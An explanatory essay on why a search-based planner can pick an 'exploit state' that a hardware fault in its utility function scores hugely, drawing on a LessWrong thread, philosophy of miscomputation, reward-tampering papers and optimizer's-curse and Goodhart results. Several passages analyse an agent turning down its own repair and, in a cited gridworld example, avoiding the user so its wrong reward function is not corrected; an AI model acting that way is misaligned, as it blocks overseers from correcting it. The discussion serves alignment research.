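# Why an agent's search can return states that the agent itself would reject

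## An agent that would reject the state its own search returns

A program that plans by search considers many possible courses of action, predicts where each would lead, scores each predicted outcome, and takes the course of action whose outcome scores best. Chess programs, route finders and much industrial scheduling software work roughly this way. People who write about advanced AI often model an agent this way too, where an agent is a system that chooses its actions for their results.

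Take a program that plans a city's bus service. Its *candidate generator* proposes timetables. Its *world model* takes a timetable and predicts the state of the city that would follow: who gets to work on time, how long the queues are, what the fuel costs. Its *utility function* evaluates that predicted state and turns it into a single number, higher for better. A *selection rule* compares the numbers and keeps the timetable with the highest one. In symbols, let P be the set of plans that the generator proposes, M(p) the world that the model predicts for plan p, and H the utility function as the machine actually computes it. The agent then carries out

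p* = argmax H(M(p)), over all p in P,

which is the plan whose predicted world gets the highest number. To call one world "preferred" by such an agent means only that H returns a larger number for it.

H is software running on a physical machine, and on some inputs it may differ from the function its designers intended. Suppose it is right almost everywhere but wildly wrong on one input. Because the agent selects whatever scores highest, that one error can determine what it does. This can happen even to an agent that would say no if asked whether it wanted to act on a scoring error.

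Chantiel put the problem in this form in *Chantiel's Shortform*, a running page of brief posts on the web forum LessWrong, and debated it with commenters. The thread probably dates from 2021, because another entry on the page mentions a recent question about iterated amplification, a proposed method of training AI systems. Chantiel posted that question, *Is iterated amplification really more powerful than imitation?*, on 2 August 2021.

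### The loop and the faulty plan

Chantiel assumes that the designers have a correct and tractable mathematical specification of what they want, and that their programmers implement it without a single software bug. The hardware can still cause errors. In some memory chips, rapidly and repeatedly accessing one row of cells can flip a bit in a neighbouring row. Attackers have used this effect, called rowhammer, to take control of computers. Some description of a possible world might happen to produce this access pattern while the utility function is processing it, flipping a bit during the calculation and making the function return an enormous number.

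To make the consequence easy to trace, Chantiel assumes that the agent knows for certain which world each plan would bring about, and that it has the computing power to go through every plan there is. The planner then fits in a few lines (the names here differ from the original):

```
best = nothing
for plan in all_plans:
    if score(world(plan)) > score(world(best)):
        best = plan
carry out best
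```

Ordinary worlds score between 0 and 1, but one world makes the hardware return 999,999,999. The example below runs the loop on the bus planner, with invented plans and ordinary scores. Doing nothing scores 0.

| Step | Plan | Value the designers intend | Score the machine returns | Plan held after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the current timetable | 0.55 | 0.55 | Current timetable |
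| 2 | Add buses at rush hour | 0.78 | 0.78 | Rush-hour buses |
| 3 | Halve the night service | 0.31 | 0.31 | Rush-hour buses |
| 4 | Park the whole fleet in a spiral on the airport road | 0.02 | 999,999,999 | Spiral |
| 5 | Redraw the routes around the new hospital | 0.91 | 0.91 | Spiral |

For three steps the program behaves sensibly. It chooses the current timetable over doing nothing, replaces it with the rush-hour buses, and rejects the cut to the night service. At step 4 it switches to the spiral, because 999,999,999 is greater than 0.78. At step 5 it rejects the best timetable in the table, because 0.91 is not greater than 999,999,999. A different order would give the same result, since the spiral would displace any ordinary plan and only another faulty world with a higher number could displace the spiral. The buses go to the airport road, and every line of the program has worked as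 written.

A world like the one at step 4 is an *exploit state* (W), an input that the implemented function scores very highly because of a fault, while the intended function gives it an ordinary or low value. "Exploit" comes from computer security, but here it doesn't imply that anyone went looking for the fault.

The loop scores the plan it is holding afresh at every comparison, and this puts a condition on the kind of fault that can do the damage. If the bit flip were a one-off accident, the spiral would get its proper 0.02 at step 5 and lose to the hospital routes. So the thought experiment needs a fault that recurs whenever the same input does. Chantiel does assume this: any other copy of the function, on hardware with the same weakness, would return the same wrong number for W. (A planner that stored its old scores would need only the one accident.)

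Realistic agents are uncertain about where their plans will lead. They are usually designed to handle this by ranking plans by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's score multiplied by its probability. Chantiel doubted that this would help, and it seems to make matters worse. A plan with a one-in-a-million chance of ending in W, and otherwise worth nothing, has an expected score of about 1,000, while no ordinary plan can score above 1. The chance of W has to fall to about one in a billion before the best ordinary plans score as high.

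The result does not depend on stepping through plans one at a time. Chantiel suggests thinking of the search as a *black-box optimiser*, a procedure that takes a function and a set of candidates and returns a high-scoring candidate, by some method its users need not know. W scores very highly, so someone who knows nothing else about the procedure has no reason to expect it to pass W over. The function also need not be a utility function. An agent might rate models of the world by how likely they are to be correct and search for the model with the highest rating. It could then end up with a model that makes the hardware wrongly return a probability of 1, and it would go on to plan with that model.

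One commenter thought this a small risk compared with the others. They attributed at least 80 per cent of the chance of ending up with a misaligned AI to nobody working out how to align one, and most of the remainder to mistakes in coding or training a sound design. They argued that hardware is fairly reliable by comparison, since its accidental faults mostly crash the program and rowhammer takes an attacker's skill and effort. The percentages are one person's guess, but the contrast between software and hardware seems fair, and Chantiel agreed with it for an arbitrary complex program. A planner, though, is unusual because it picks out the inputs with extreme scores and acts on them.

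*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a procedure selects for high scores. One rough measure is the number of candidates it compares. Suppose that one world description in a billion triggers the fault, and that the candidate generator draws descriptions at random. A planner that compares a thousand of them has about a one-in-a-million chance of encountering W. A planner that compares ten billion is almost certain to encounter W and will then select it. An ordinary program given the same input would produce one bad number and carry on. The one-in-a-billion figure is made up, and nobody in the thread offered a real one. If the generator never proposed a plan leading to W, the fault would be harmless however many candidates the planner compared. One objection is that an optimiser that receives only scores cannot look for hardware faults, so it could find one only by chance.

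### Scoring a plan and judging the search

This does seem paradoxical. The agent's preferences are whatever H returns, and H gives a low score to acting on hardware faults. Yet by maximising H, the agent acts on a hardware fault.

A commenter pressed this point by asking whether the agent would prefer a future in which it keeps planning with the faulty utility function or one in which it plans with a repaired version. Chantiel at first answered that it would quite possibly prefer to keep the faulty function. With the repaired one, it would stop pursuing W, a world that the faulty function scores at 999,999,999.

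The commenter replied that the faulty function is wrong only about W, so it must rank these two futures as the intended function does, and the intended function favours the repair. Chantiel agreed that this holds, but only until the agent comes across W.

The same function H can return very different values for two descriptions of the same events. If the machine runs H on the complete description of W, including the position of every bus in the spiral, the memory malfunctions and H returns 999,999,999. If it runs H on a general description, such as "a hardware fault has made my planner settle on an arbitrary world, and I am bringing that world about", H works as its designers intended and returns a low value. A particular pattern of data triggers the fault, and the general description does not contain it.

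*Scoring a plan* means using the utility function to evaluate the world that the plan leads to. The loop does this for every candidate world, including W. *Judging the search* means using the same function to evaluate what happens if the agent plans by this method. The loop never does this, because no line calls the function on a description of the planning procedure itself.

The agent's disapproval is therefore only hypothetical, because H would return a low number only if some part of the program applied it to the second question. Chantiel argues that even if the agent does consider that question and gets the answer "not desirable", the answer can't affect where the search goes unless the designers, or the agent itself, have connected it to the procedure that picks candidates. Chantiel had never heard of an optimisation algorithm with such a connection, though it seemed possible to build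 one.

An agent might consider an enormous number of worlds before its first action, so W could turn up in the first round of planning, before the agent has thought about faults in its own hardware. Chantiel held that it would then be too late to consider them, because the agent would already have found W and its huge score. This is clearly right for the loop above, since the program goes straight from the highest score to action. It is less clear for an agent that stops to review the winning plan, because that agent could still describe its situation in general terms, run H on that description, and get the low number.

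### No change of goals and no stolen reward

One early reply in the thread called the idea reward hacking, or wireheading. These terms belong to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from an external reward signal. A wireheading system acts to control that signal. If the city trained its bus planner on passenger satisfaction scores, the planner might break into the database and enter top scores.

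Chantiel had in mind a different kind of agent, one that has no reward signal to seize and whose utility function takes descriptions of possible worlds. The wrong number arises during planning, before the agent has acted. The agent then turns the real world into W, which need not involve computers or sensors. In the bus example, W is a traffic jam.

The same commenter also argued from goal preservation. An agent that considers rewriting its utility function has to evaluate the rewrite with its current function. A version of itself with other goals would do worse by the current ones, so the agent leaves the function alone. This is a good argument against expecting agents to change their own goals, but it doesn't apply to Chantiel's case, where the code stays the same. A rowhammer fault need not do lasting damage. The function that returns 999,999,999 for W is the one the programmers installed,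 and it would have returned the same number on the first day if anyone had run it on W.

Some of the confusion came from the opening post, which described an AI that would "hack" its own utility function. Chantiel later called that wording a mistake, since it sounded as though the agent altered its code. A comparison with people did not help much either. It supposed that a very specific thought about some future, perhaps one involving paperclips, could make anyone who had it pursue that future relentlessly. People who suspected in advance that such thoughts existed might train themselves to avoid them, but it would be too late once they had happened on one. Chantiel soon abandoned the comparison as "bizarre and rather stupid". It is misleading in at least one respect, because the thought changes what the person wants from then on, whereas the planner's utility function stays the same after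 it finds W.

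## Three things called the utility function

Some of the disagreement in the LessWrong thread arose because people used "utility function" for three different things. One commenter separated them and gave each a letter.

S is the function that the designers specified. It is a mathematical object, like the square root, and has a value for every possible world whether or not anyone computes it. Its value is 0.02 for the world in which the bus fleet stands in a spiral on the airport road. H is the function that the running code and hardware compute, and it returns 999,999,999 for the spiral. R is the function that the program passes to its optimiser to maximise. Its value for the spiral depends on how the designers built the agent.

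The commenter took S to be the function written in the software. Chantiel had assumed that the software contains no bugs, so in the thought experiment this is also the function the designers intend. In practice, a bug would make the two functions differ. S is more useful as a name for the function the designers intend, because the difference between S and H then includes every kind of fault, whether in the code or in the memory chips.

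### Who handed H to the optimiser?

The commenter asked, "Who chose to pass H into the optimizer?" An optimiser maximises the objective that a line of the program gives it, and a person wrote that line. The designers want S maximised, and so does the agent, at least where the hardware flaw doesn't come into play. The commenter therefore thought that an agent with R = H had a design fault before any bit flipped.

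Chantiel agreed that this was a flaw, but had never come across a planning algorithm or an AI design without it. One example was A*, a standard algorithm for finding the cheapest route through a network. A programmer who wants the cheapest plan in a search space s, according to a cost function f, writes something like

```
return a_star(f, s)
```

The programmer who writes this line has the mathematical function S in mind and types its name. But whenever A* needs a cost, the computer runs the code for f on its own hardware, and A* gets whatever number comes back. The search therefore receives H, although the programmer didn't decide to pass it.

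Perhaps the agent could choose a better R for itself. Chantiel considered this and found the same problem one level up. The agent would have to compare candidate functions by what would happen if it planned with each of them:

R = argmax H(the world in which I plan with r), over all candidate functions r.

This comparison uses H, so one of the descriptions it evaluates could trigger a fault in H, and the agent would then adopt an arbitrary function as its objective. Another layer of checking would also use H and so have the same problem. Chantiel knew of no concrete solution. The regress may be less serious than it looks, because an agent that chooses among a dozen candidate functions, described in general terms, is very unlikely to trigger a one-in-a-billion fault.

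Some optimisers also never call the function at all. In linear programming, the objective is a weighted sum of the quantities to choose, and the solver takes the weights as data and works out algebraically where the maximum lies. Its R is a written representation of S. The solver's arithmetic still depends on hardware and can go wrong, but it doesn't inherit an error that H makes on one particular input. So Chantiel's worry doesn't cover every optimiser. It does seem to cover the kind of agent in the thread, since nobody could write down the value of a whole world as a weighted sum. (Whether a search that merely calls H would ever find W is a separate question, and the same commenter thought that it would not.)

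### What "the agent would reject it" can mean

Saying that the agent would reject W can mean that S gives W a low value. This is true by definition, because W is an input that H scores far above its value under S. But no part of the planner uses S, so S(W) = 0.02 counts as the agent's own rejection only if S belongs to the agent in some other sense, which needs an argument.

It can also mean that H returns a low number for a description such as "I am acting on a scoring fault" (call it D). H(D) is a fact about the machine that anyone with access to the code could check. But a low H(D) is no evidence about the score of W, and it need not mean that H penalizes faults as such. The bus planner's function scores queues, journeys and fuel. It gives D a low value because a world picked more or less at random would probably have terrible buses. If the description added that the fault happened to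 pick an excellent timetable, H would return a high number.

A stronger claim is that the agent would prefer to have the fault repaired. This preference is between two futures open to the agent, so the agent can act on it. Vladimir Nesov, the commenter who had asked Chantiel about repair, argued that even the faulty agent would have this preference.

### Nesov's argument for repair

Nesov thought that Chantiel kept appealing to what a powerful agent could do, when the question was what it would be motivated to do. He asked how the agent would compare two worlds. In X, the agent runs the faulty code, so a query about W returns 999,999,999. In Y, it runs sound code, so the same query returns 0.02. His argument goes like this:

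1. H and S differ only on the input W.
2. Neither X nor Y is W.
3. So H gives X and Y the same values as S does.
4. S gives Y the higher value, because a planner that works is better for the city than one that may park its buses on the airport road.
5. So H also gives Y the higher value, and the faulty agent prefers to be repaired.

Suppose the faulty planner has an even chance of settling on some useless arrangement worth 0.02, and otherwise finds the hospital routes, worth 0.91. X is then worth (0.5 × 0.02) + (0.5 × 0.91) = 0.465. Suppose also that the repair delays the new timetable a little, so Y is worth 0.90. H's values for X and Y are both correct as long as the agent thinks of the useless arrangement only as "some useless arrangement".

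Chantiel's first answer, that the agent would turn down the repair to keep the enormous score of W, fails at step 3. That score belongs to W, so it can't explain how H ranks two other worlds. But Chantiel's later point, that repair loses its appeal once the agent has found W, is also right. The two functions rank the three worlds as follows:

| Function | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
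| S | Y (0.90) | X (0.465) | W (0.02) |
| H | W (999,999,999) | Y (0.90) | X (0.465) |

The faulty agent prefers being repaired to not being repaired, and it prefers W to either. Before it finds W, staying unrepaired has a poor expected outcome. After it finds W, staying unrepaired is how it can get W, and a repair would interfere with that.

Step 2 is the weakest part of the argument. X covers many possible futures, and in some of them the agent brings about W. If the agent's world model fills in the details of those futures before H scores them, evaluating X involves running H on W. With the same even chance, the result is about 500 million instead of 0.465. A sound utility function would give the same result either way, because it would value a vague prospect at the average value of the detailed futures it might turn into. H's result depends on when the agent fills in the details, so Nesov's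 argument works for an agent that thinks about its own faults in general terms but fails for one that works out every future in full detail. Even where the argument works, the agent has to make the repair before its search finds W.

Chantiel noticed that this conflicts with the argument from goal preservation, and asked whether that argument is wrong if a faulty agent wants to change H into S. Nesov replied that damage makes it unclear which part of the system describes its goals, and that the agent may stop behaving like something that pursues goals at all. A repair can restore a part that clearly describes goals, though not necessarily the goals the agent had before the damage. On this view, the repair isn't simply a change of goals from H to S, because it isn't clear that H ever described the agent's goals.

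### Which function the machine computes

Chantiel and Nesov briefly disagreed about whether the planner was running as designed. Chantiel said it was, since the programmers had built a function with this weakness, and its behavior only went against their intent. Nesov replied that by "design" he had meant the intent. They soon cleared this up, but philosophers have argued for decades over whether anything about a machine itself makes one of its outputs an error.

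In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 and who now works out that 68 + 57 = 125. A sceptic says that the answer should have been 5. According to the sceptic, this person never meant addition by "plus", but a function called quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise 5.

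Every sum the person has ever done fits both functions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that the person's disposition to answer 125 doesn't settle which function they mean. If dispositions settled what people mean, nobody could make a systematic mistake, because someone who always answered 10 when asked for 6 + 5 would mean something else by "plus".

Kripke hinted at a version for machines in a footnote to the book and developed it in unpublished talks. Buechner (2011), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, reconstructed the argument, partly from recordings. Real computers break down, so none matches its mathematical description perfectly. We can't recognise a breakdown without knowing which function the computer is computing, and we can't work out which function that is without setting its breakdowns aside. Feser (2012), in *kripke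 contra computationalism*, applies this to a machine that answers 5 when asked for 68 + 57. It may be a broken adding machine or a working quus machine. Asking the programmer would settle the matter, but only by using information from outside the machine.

The faulty planner has almost exactly this form:

H(w) = S(w), if w is not W; otherwise 999,999,999.

We can describe the planner as a machine that computes S but malfunctions on W, or as one that computes H correctly. The fault recurs whenever the machine evaluates W, so rerunning the calculation doesn't help, just as it doesn't with the person who always answers 10.

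Several readers of Feser's post objected that engineers can look inside the machine. One former programmer argued that if we found a calculator on an alien planet, we could tell from its logic gates whether it was built to add or to quadd. This is a good reply to anyone who looks only at inputs and outputs, but it doesn't settle the rowhammer case. A circuit diagram leaves out the disturbance between neighbouring rows of memory cells, and a machine that matched the diagram would compute S. A full physical description of the chip includes that disturbance, and a machine that matches this description computes H. Engineers have a good reason to treat the diagram as the standard, but that reason comes from what they want the chip for, not from the chip itself.

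Stabler (1987) replied in *Kripke on functionalism and automata* that the usual account of physical computation avoids Kripke's criticism without circularity. If Stabler is right, there is a fact about which function the planner computes, but that function could still be H.

There is also a small literature on *miscomputation*, the ways computing can go wrong. Piccinini (2015), in *The Importance of Miscomputation*, counts both malfunctions of the system and mistakes by its designer, programmer or user as miscomputation. Fresco and Primiero (2013), in *Miscomputation*, sort the errors by the level of design or implementation at which they arise, and treat malfunction as only one type. Dewhurst (2014), in *Mechanistic miscomputation*, objects that someone else's error can't make a physically sound mechanism miscompute. On this view, a planner with a programming bug correctly computes a function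 nobody wanted. A rowhammer flip is different, because the memory itself fails to keep its stored bits.

The planner maximises H whether the cause is a bug or a bit flip. The cause affects only whom to blame and what to fix. Tucker's *How to Explain Miscomputation* makes the most useful point for predicting what the agent will do. A system that miscomputes is still computing something, so an explanation of the error has to identify what that is. Tucker calls this the system's actual function, and calls what the system ought to do its proper function. H is the planner's actual function, and S is its proper function if it has one.

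The usual reason for calling S the agent's own is that the designers meant the machine to compute it. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* defends a strong version of this view, in which an artefact's intended function is a real feature of the artefact, and its malfunctions are just as real. On that view, S belongs to the planner much as telling the time is still the function of a stopped clock. But a clock can have that function without rejecting anything when it fails. If the designers' intentions are all that connects S to the machine, then "the agent would reject W" means only that the designers would reject W. *Machine Intentions* disputes a broader argument of this kind, that a machine's agency is at most derived from its designer's.

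A more substantial connection would be a part of the agent that compares H with S and acts on the difference. For example, the agent might keep a copy of the specification, run a second implementation on different hardware, and treat any disagreement as a reason to distrust the score. Such an agent could reject W in a way that affects its actions. The loop in Chantiel's example has no such check. If asked in general terms, it would disapprove of acting on a fault and would prefer repair, but it seems too much to say that it wants S maximised.

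### Judging futures by the present function

An existing method for dealing with *tampering*, in which an agent changes the function that evaluates it, seems to help here. If an agent aims to get high numbers out of a box that issues rewards, taking control of the box is a very effective plan. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a remedy from Daniel Dewey, in which the agent runs its description of a possible future through the box it has now, rather than predicting what the box will output in that future. A plan to take over the box then has to score well on the current box, which it won't. Dewey called such an agent an *observation-utility maximiser*.

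In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out mathematically when an agent would change its own utility function. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface with a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. If the agent values each future by the function it will have at that point, it makes the change, gets the maximum score forever, and stops caring about chess. If it uses its present function and also predicts how it would play after the change, it sees that it would win fewer games and leaves the function alone.

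The agent has to judge outcomes by its present utility function and also foresee how a change to itself would affect its later actions. If it used its present function but failed to foresee that effect, it would be indifferent to changes in itself and might make a harmful one by accident. Everitt and colleagues proved that if an agent does both, every later version of it acts as well, by the standard of the original function, as the original agent would have done.

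A later paper gives a formula that makes the method easy to compare with Chantiel's problem. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call it current-reward-function optimisation and trace it to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2007. Let xₜ be the state of the world at time t, and let θₜ be the settings of the implemented reward function at that time. An ordinary reinforcement learner, deciding at time k, tries to maximise the sum over future times t of

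reward(xₜ, θₜ).

An agent that uses its current function maximises the sum of

reward(xₜ, θₖ).

The only difference is that θₖ, the settings at the moment of decision, replaces θₜ. Tampering works by changing the later settings, which no longer appear in the sum. But bringing about W doesn't change any settings, so θₜ equals θₖ throughout and the two sums are identical.

To illustrate the same point with invented numbers, suppose the bus planner can also leave the buses in the depot and rewrite its scoring code to return 1,000 for everything.

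| Plan | Value the designers intend | Score from the function the agent will have later | Score from its present function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw the routes around the hospital | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Rewrite the scoring code, leave buses in the depot | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Park the fleet in a spiral | 0.02 | 999,999,999 | 999,999,999 |

When the agent judges plans by its present utility function, the rewriting plan's score drops from 1,000 to 0.01. The spiral's score doesn't change, because the error behind it is in the present function.

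None of these researchers claimed otherwise. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter distinguish tampering from "reward gaming", in which an agent exploits a flawed reward function without changing it, and they offer their method only against tampering. W is closer to gaming, although the flaw here is in the hardware, while in gaming it is usually in what the designers specified. The 2016 proof measures success by the agent's original utility function and assumes that this function captures what people want, or that H equals S. Everitt, Filan and colleagues admit that their result is "of little consolation if the original utility function is bad".

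An agent that judges outcomes by its present reward function can even protect an error in that function. In an example from Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, an agent in a small simulated world pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. It gets corrected if the agent walks past the user. Tiles elsewhere let the agent alter the function itself.

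An ordinary reinforcement learner uses these tiles to make both rocks and diamonds valuable, and collects both. An agent that judges by its current function and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour avoids both the tiles and the user, and keeps collecting rocks. A variant that ignores this effect of a correction doesn't avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds. The user supplies the right function, and the agent's method of evaluation only determines whether the agent interferes with the correction.

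This also helps with Chantiel's puzzle about goal preservation. The agent in the 2016 model values a prospect by averaging its present function over complete futures. If that function is H, the average for staying unrepaired includes H(W). The model keeps scores between 0 and 1, so a fault could return at most 1. With the even chance from the earlier example, staying unrepaired then scores (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.91) = 0.955, and being repaired scores 0.90, so this agent turns down the repair, as Chantiel first predicted. Nesov's agent accepts it because it considers its own faulty planning only in outline. Maximising H can therefore produce either goal preservation or a wish for repair, depending on how much detail the agent uses to describe the future.

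Another approach is to make the agent uncertain about S. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe value learning, another of Dewey's proposals, as an attempt to maximise a true utility function that the agent doesn't know. The agent treats what people do and say as evidence about that function. This at least aims at S, but it brings back some of the difficulty with tampering, because the agent's estimate changes as it learns. *Value learners & wireheading* points out that Dewey's agent weights each possible future by the beliefs about utility that it would hold in that future. The agent also still has to estimate how good each world is by a calculation on physical hardware, and a world description that made this calculation go wrong would be an exploit state.

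Uncertainty helps only if the agent also applies it to its own scores. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) argues that an agent that directly maximises its current utility function does worse than one that first refines the values behind it, and that agents should treat their utility functions as provisional hypotheses. The paper is about learning one's values, but the idea also applies to faulty memory chips. An agent that took H(W) as evidence about S(W) would notice that ordinary worlds score between 0 and 1, and that a score of nearly a billion is far more likely to come from a fault than from an excellent bus service. A fault that returned 0.97 would be much harder to catch because that score is within the ordinary range.

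## How choosing the highest score favours errors

A score of 999,999,999 for a traffic jam is an extreme case of what happens in any search with an imperfect scoring function. Suppose H's scores are slightly wrong for every plan, some too high and some too low, but right on average. The plan with the highest score will still tend to be worse than its score suggests, because it probably ranked first partly by being good and partly by being overrated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

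"The Optimizer's Curse" is about decision analysts, who estimate what several investments would be worth and recommend the best. In its simplest example, three projects are all really worth 0, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so whoever picks that project should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than estimated. With thirty such projects, the expected shortfall is about 2.

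Real differences between the projects reduce the effect, though less than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixed an error in the original simulation. If the true values of the three projects are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as first printed. The analyst still picks the best project 73 per cent of the time, even though the forecast is too high.

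The mistake is still common. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) reviewed 55 papers on data-driven decisions in *Management Science*, the journal that published the 2006 paper. All but two evaluated their decision rules by a method whose results this effect inflates.

### A larger search with ordinary errors

For a planner, let U be the score that H returns for a plan, V the value that the designers intend (the value under S), and E the error:

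U = V + E.

H's error on any given plan is fixed, so E is random only because the candidate generator draws plans at random. Suppose V and E are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution. A plan with V = 0 is then average, and one with V = 1 is one standard deviation better.

A plan that scores 4 might be worth 4 with no error, worth 0 and overrated by 4, or worth 2 and overrated by 2. The probability of each combination is proportional to exp(−(V² + E²)/2), where V is the plan's true value and E is the error in its score. V² + E² is 16 for the first two combinations and 8 for the third, so the third is the most likely, and on average a plan is worth half its score.

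The highest of 1,000 scores averages about 4.6, and the plan with that score is worth about 2.3. The highest of a million averages about 6.9, and that plan is worth about 3.4. The larger search finds a better plan, but the score rises by 2.3 and the value by only half as much. If these were the only errors, the designers would have little reason to limit the search, apart from the computation it requires.

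### One fault in a million

Now suppose that one plan in a million triggers a hardware fault and scores 999,999,999. The weakness in the memory chips has nothing to do with buses, so assume that these plans are worth 0 on average, like plans drawn at random. If a fraction p of plans is faulty, a search that draws n of them misses every faulty one with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Its chance of meeting at least one is therefore

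1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If one plan in a million is faulty, the chance that a search draws at least one faulty plan is about 0.1 per cent at 1,000 draws and 63 per cent at a million. It isn't 100 per cent at a million because some searches of that size draw two or three faulty plans and others draw none. A search that draws a faulty plan always selects it, so the selected plan's expected value is its expected value in a fault-free search multiplied by the chance of drawing no faulty plans.

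| Plans compared | Winner's score without faults | Winner's value without faults | Chance of meeting a fault | Winner's value with faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.29 | 0.1% | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.72 | 1% | 2.70 |
| 50,000 | 6.0 | 2.99 | 5% | 2.85 |
| 200,000 | 6.4 | 3.21 | 18% | 2.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.44 | 63% | 1.27 |
| 10,000,000 | 7.5 | 3.75 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

With faults, the value rises until the search compares roughly 50,000 plans and then falls. At ten million plans, the planner does no better than choosing a timetable at random. An agent that knew p could stop searching near the peak. If the fault affected one plan in a billion, the value would start to fall at around thirty million plans.

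Small tests will rarely reveal this, because at 1,000 plans per search the faulty planner and the sound one behave identically in 999 searches out of 1,000. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) proved a more general version for *best-of-n* selection, which means drawing n candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. If two scoring methods do equally well except among the top-scoring fraction δ of candidates, the expected values of their winners differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ times the range of possible values. A defect in the top millionth therefore has little effect on the expected value until n gets close to a million, so good results at one search size don't guarantee good results at larger ones. Even testing a million random plans and finding no fault would only be good evidence that p is below about three in a million.

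### Measuring how hard a search selects

The number of candidates is easier to interpret in *bits*, where each bit represents a doubling of that number. Choosing the best of 1,000 is about 10 bits of selection, and choosing the best of a million is about 20.

Counting in bits shows why the curve turns. The average maximum of n standard normal draws is slightly below √(2 log n), where log is the natural logarithm, a classical bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses to analyse best-of-n. The winner's value therefore grows roughly as the square root of the number of bits, and going from 10 bits to 20 improves it by about half. The chance of meeting a rare fault roughly doubles with every bit until it gets close to 1, so it soon overtakes the gain in value.

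Researchers who work on language models often use a different measure, the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. It compares how often each output comes out of the search with how often the generator alone would produce it. For best-of-n the usual formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Each candidate has a rank u between 0 and 1, which is the share of the generator's output that it beats. A random candidate is equally likely to have any rank, while the rank of the best of n has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density for the winner, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n nats. Dividing by 0.693 converts this to bits, giving about 8.5 bits for 1,000 candidates and 18.5 bits for a million. These figures are a little less than the simple count because the winner of 1,000 draws isn't always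 in the top thousandth.

The formula assumes that no two candidates tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that in general it is only an upper bound. For example, if a generator proposes only two timetables, equally often, the divergence can never exceed 1 bit, but the formula gives 18.5 bits for a million draws. The formula also assumes independent draws, so it may greatly underestimate how strongly a search selects when the search uses earlier scores to decide what to try next.

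A more serious problem is that a planner can have an enormous average score while diverging only slightly from the generator. A planner that picks a faulty plan 1 per cent of the time and otherwise behaves exactly like the generator has an average score of about ten million, but a divergence of only about 0.12 bits. Best-of-n can't combine such a high score with so little divergence, because it never makes any output more than n times as likely as it was under the generator. It would need about 10,000 candidates to pick a faulty plan 1 per cent of the time, and the formula gives a divergence of nearly 12 bits for that many.

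### Light and heavy tails

The normal errors and the rare fault represent two general cases. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved results for both. What matters is how quickly large errors become rare. Errors are *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an error greater than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that for every t > 0

e^(tx) × P(E > x) → ∞ as x grows.

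Normal errors are light-tailed. Errors that follow a power law are heavy-tailed.

Suppose that V and E are independent, and look only at candidates that score at least t.

- If V has a finite average and E has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, the average value of these candidates returns to that of the whole population as t grows. Selection ends up achieving nothing. (The proof needs a slightly stronger property than heavy tails, and it needs t^q × P(V > t)/P(E > t) to go to 0 for some q > 1.)
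- If V has a finite average but no upper limit, and P(E > t + 1)/P(E > t) goes to 0, the average value of these candidates grows without limit.

If the errors have light tails, a high score is more likely to come from a fairly good plan with a fairly large error than from an extreme value of either one, so it is evidence of both a good plan and a lucky error. If the errors have heavy tails, a huge score most likely comes from a single huge error, and the plan is no better than it would have been anyway. The bus fault has a largest possible score, so it isn't strictly heavy-tailed, but it has the same effect in any search of practical size.

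Kwa and colleagues mainly studied training language models against a learned reward, where developers often penalise KL divergence from the original model. They proved that if the reward is heavy-tailed, a model can have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence. Their construction raises the probability of outputs that score above t to c/t. These outputs then contribute at least c to the average score, and the divergence they cause shrinks to zero as t grows. The planner with an average score of ten million uses the same method.

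Best-of-n is less exposed to this problem. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) covers rewards whose tails shrink at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to scale, for some θ > 0. For these rewards, the reward from best-of-n grows no faster than about (log n)^(1/θ). But this bound only limits the score, and a search can lose all its value without the score becoming very large.

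The designers' values in the bus example are bounded, since they lie between 0 and 1. Gui and colleagues analysed the case where V is bounded and E is independent of it. With normal errors, the chosen plan's value approaches the best possible as the search grows. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the average. With errors whose tails are exactly exponential, such as Laplace errors, it levels off in between. If V is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and the Laplace errors have an average size of 0.1, the value levels off at about 0.90. If their average size is 1, it levels off at 0.58, only slightly above the 0.5 that a random plan averages.

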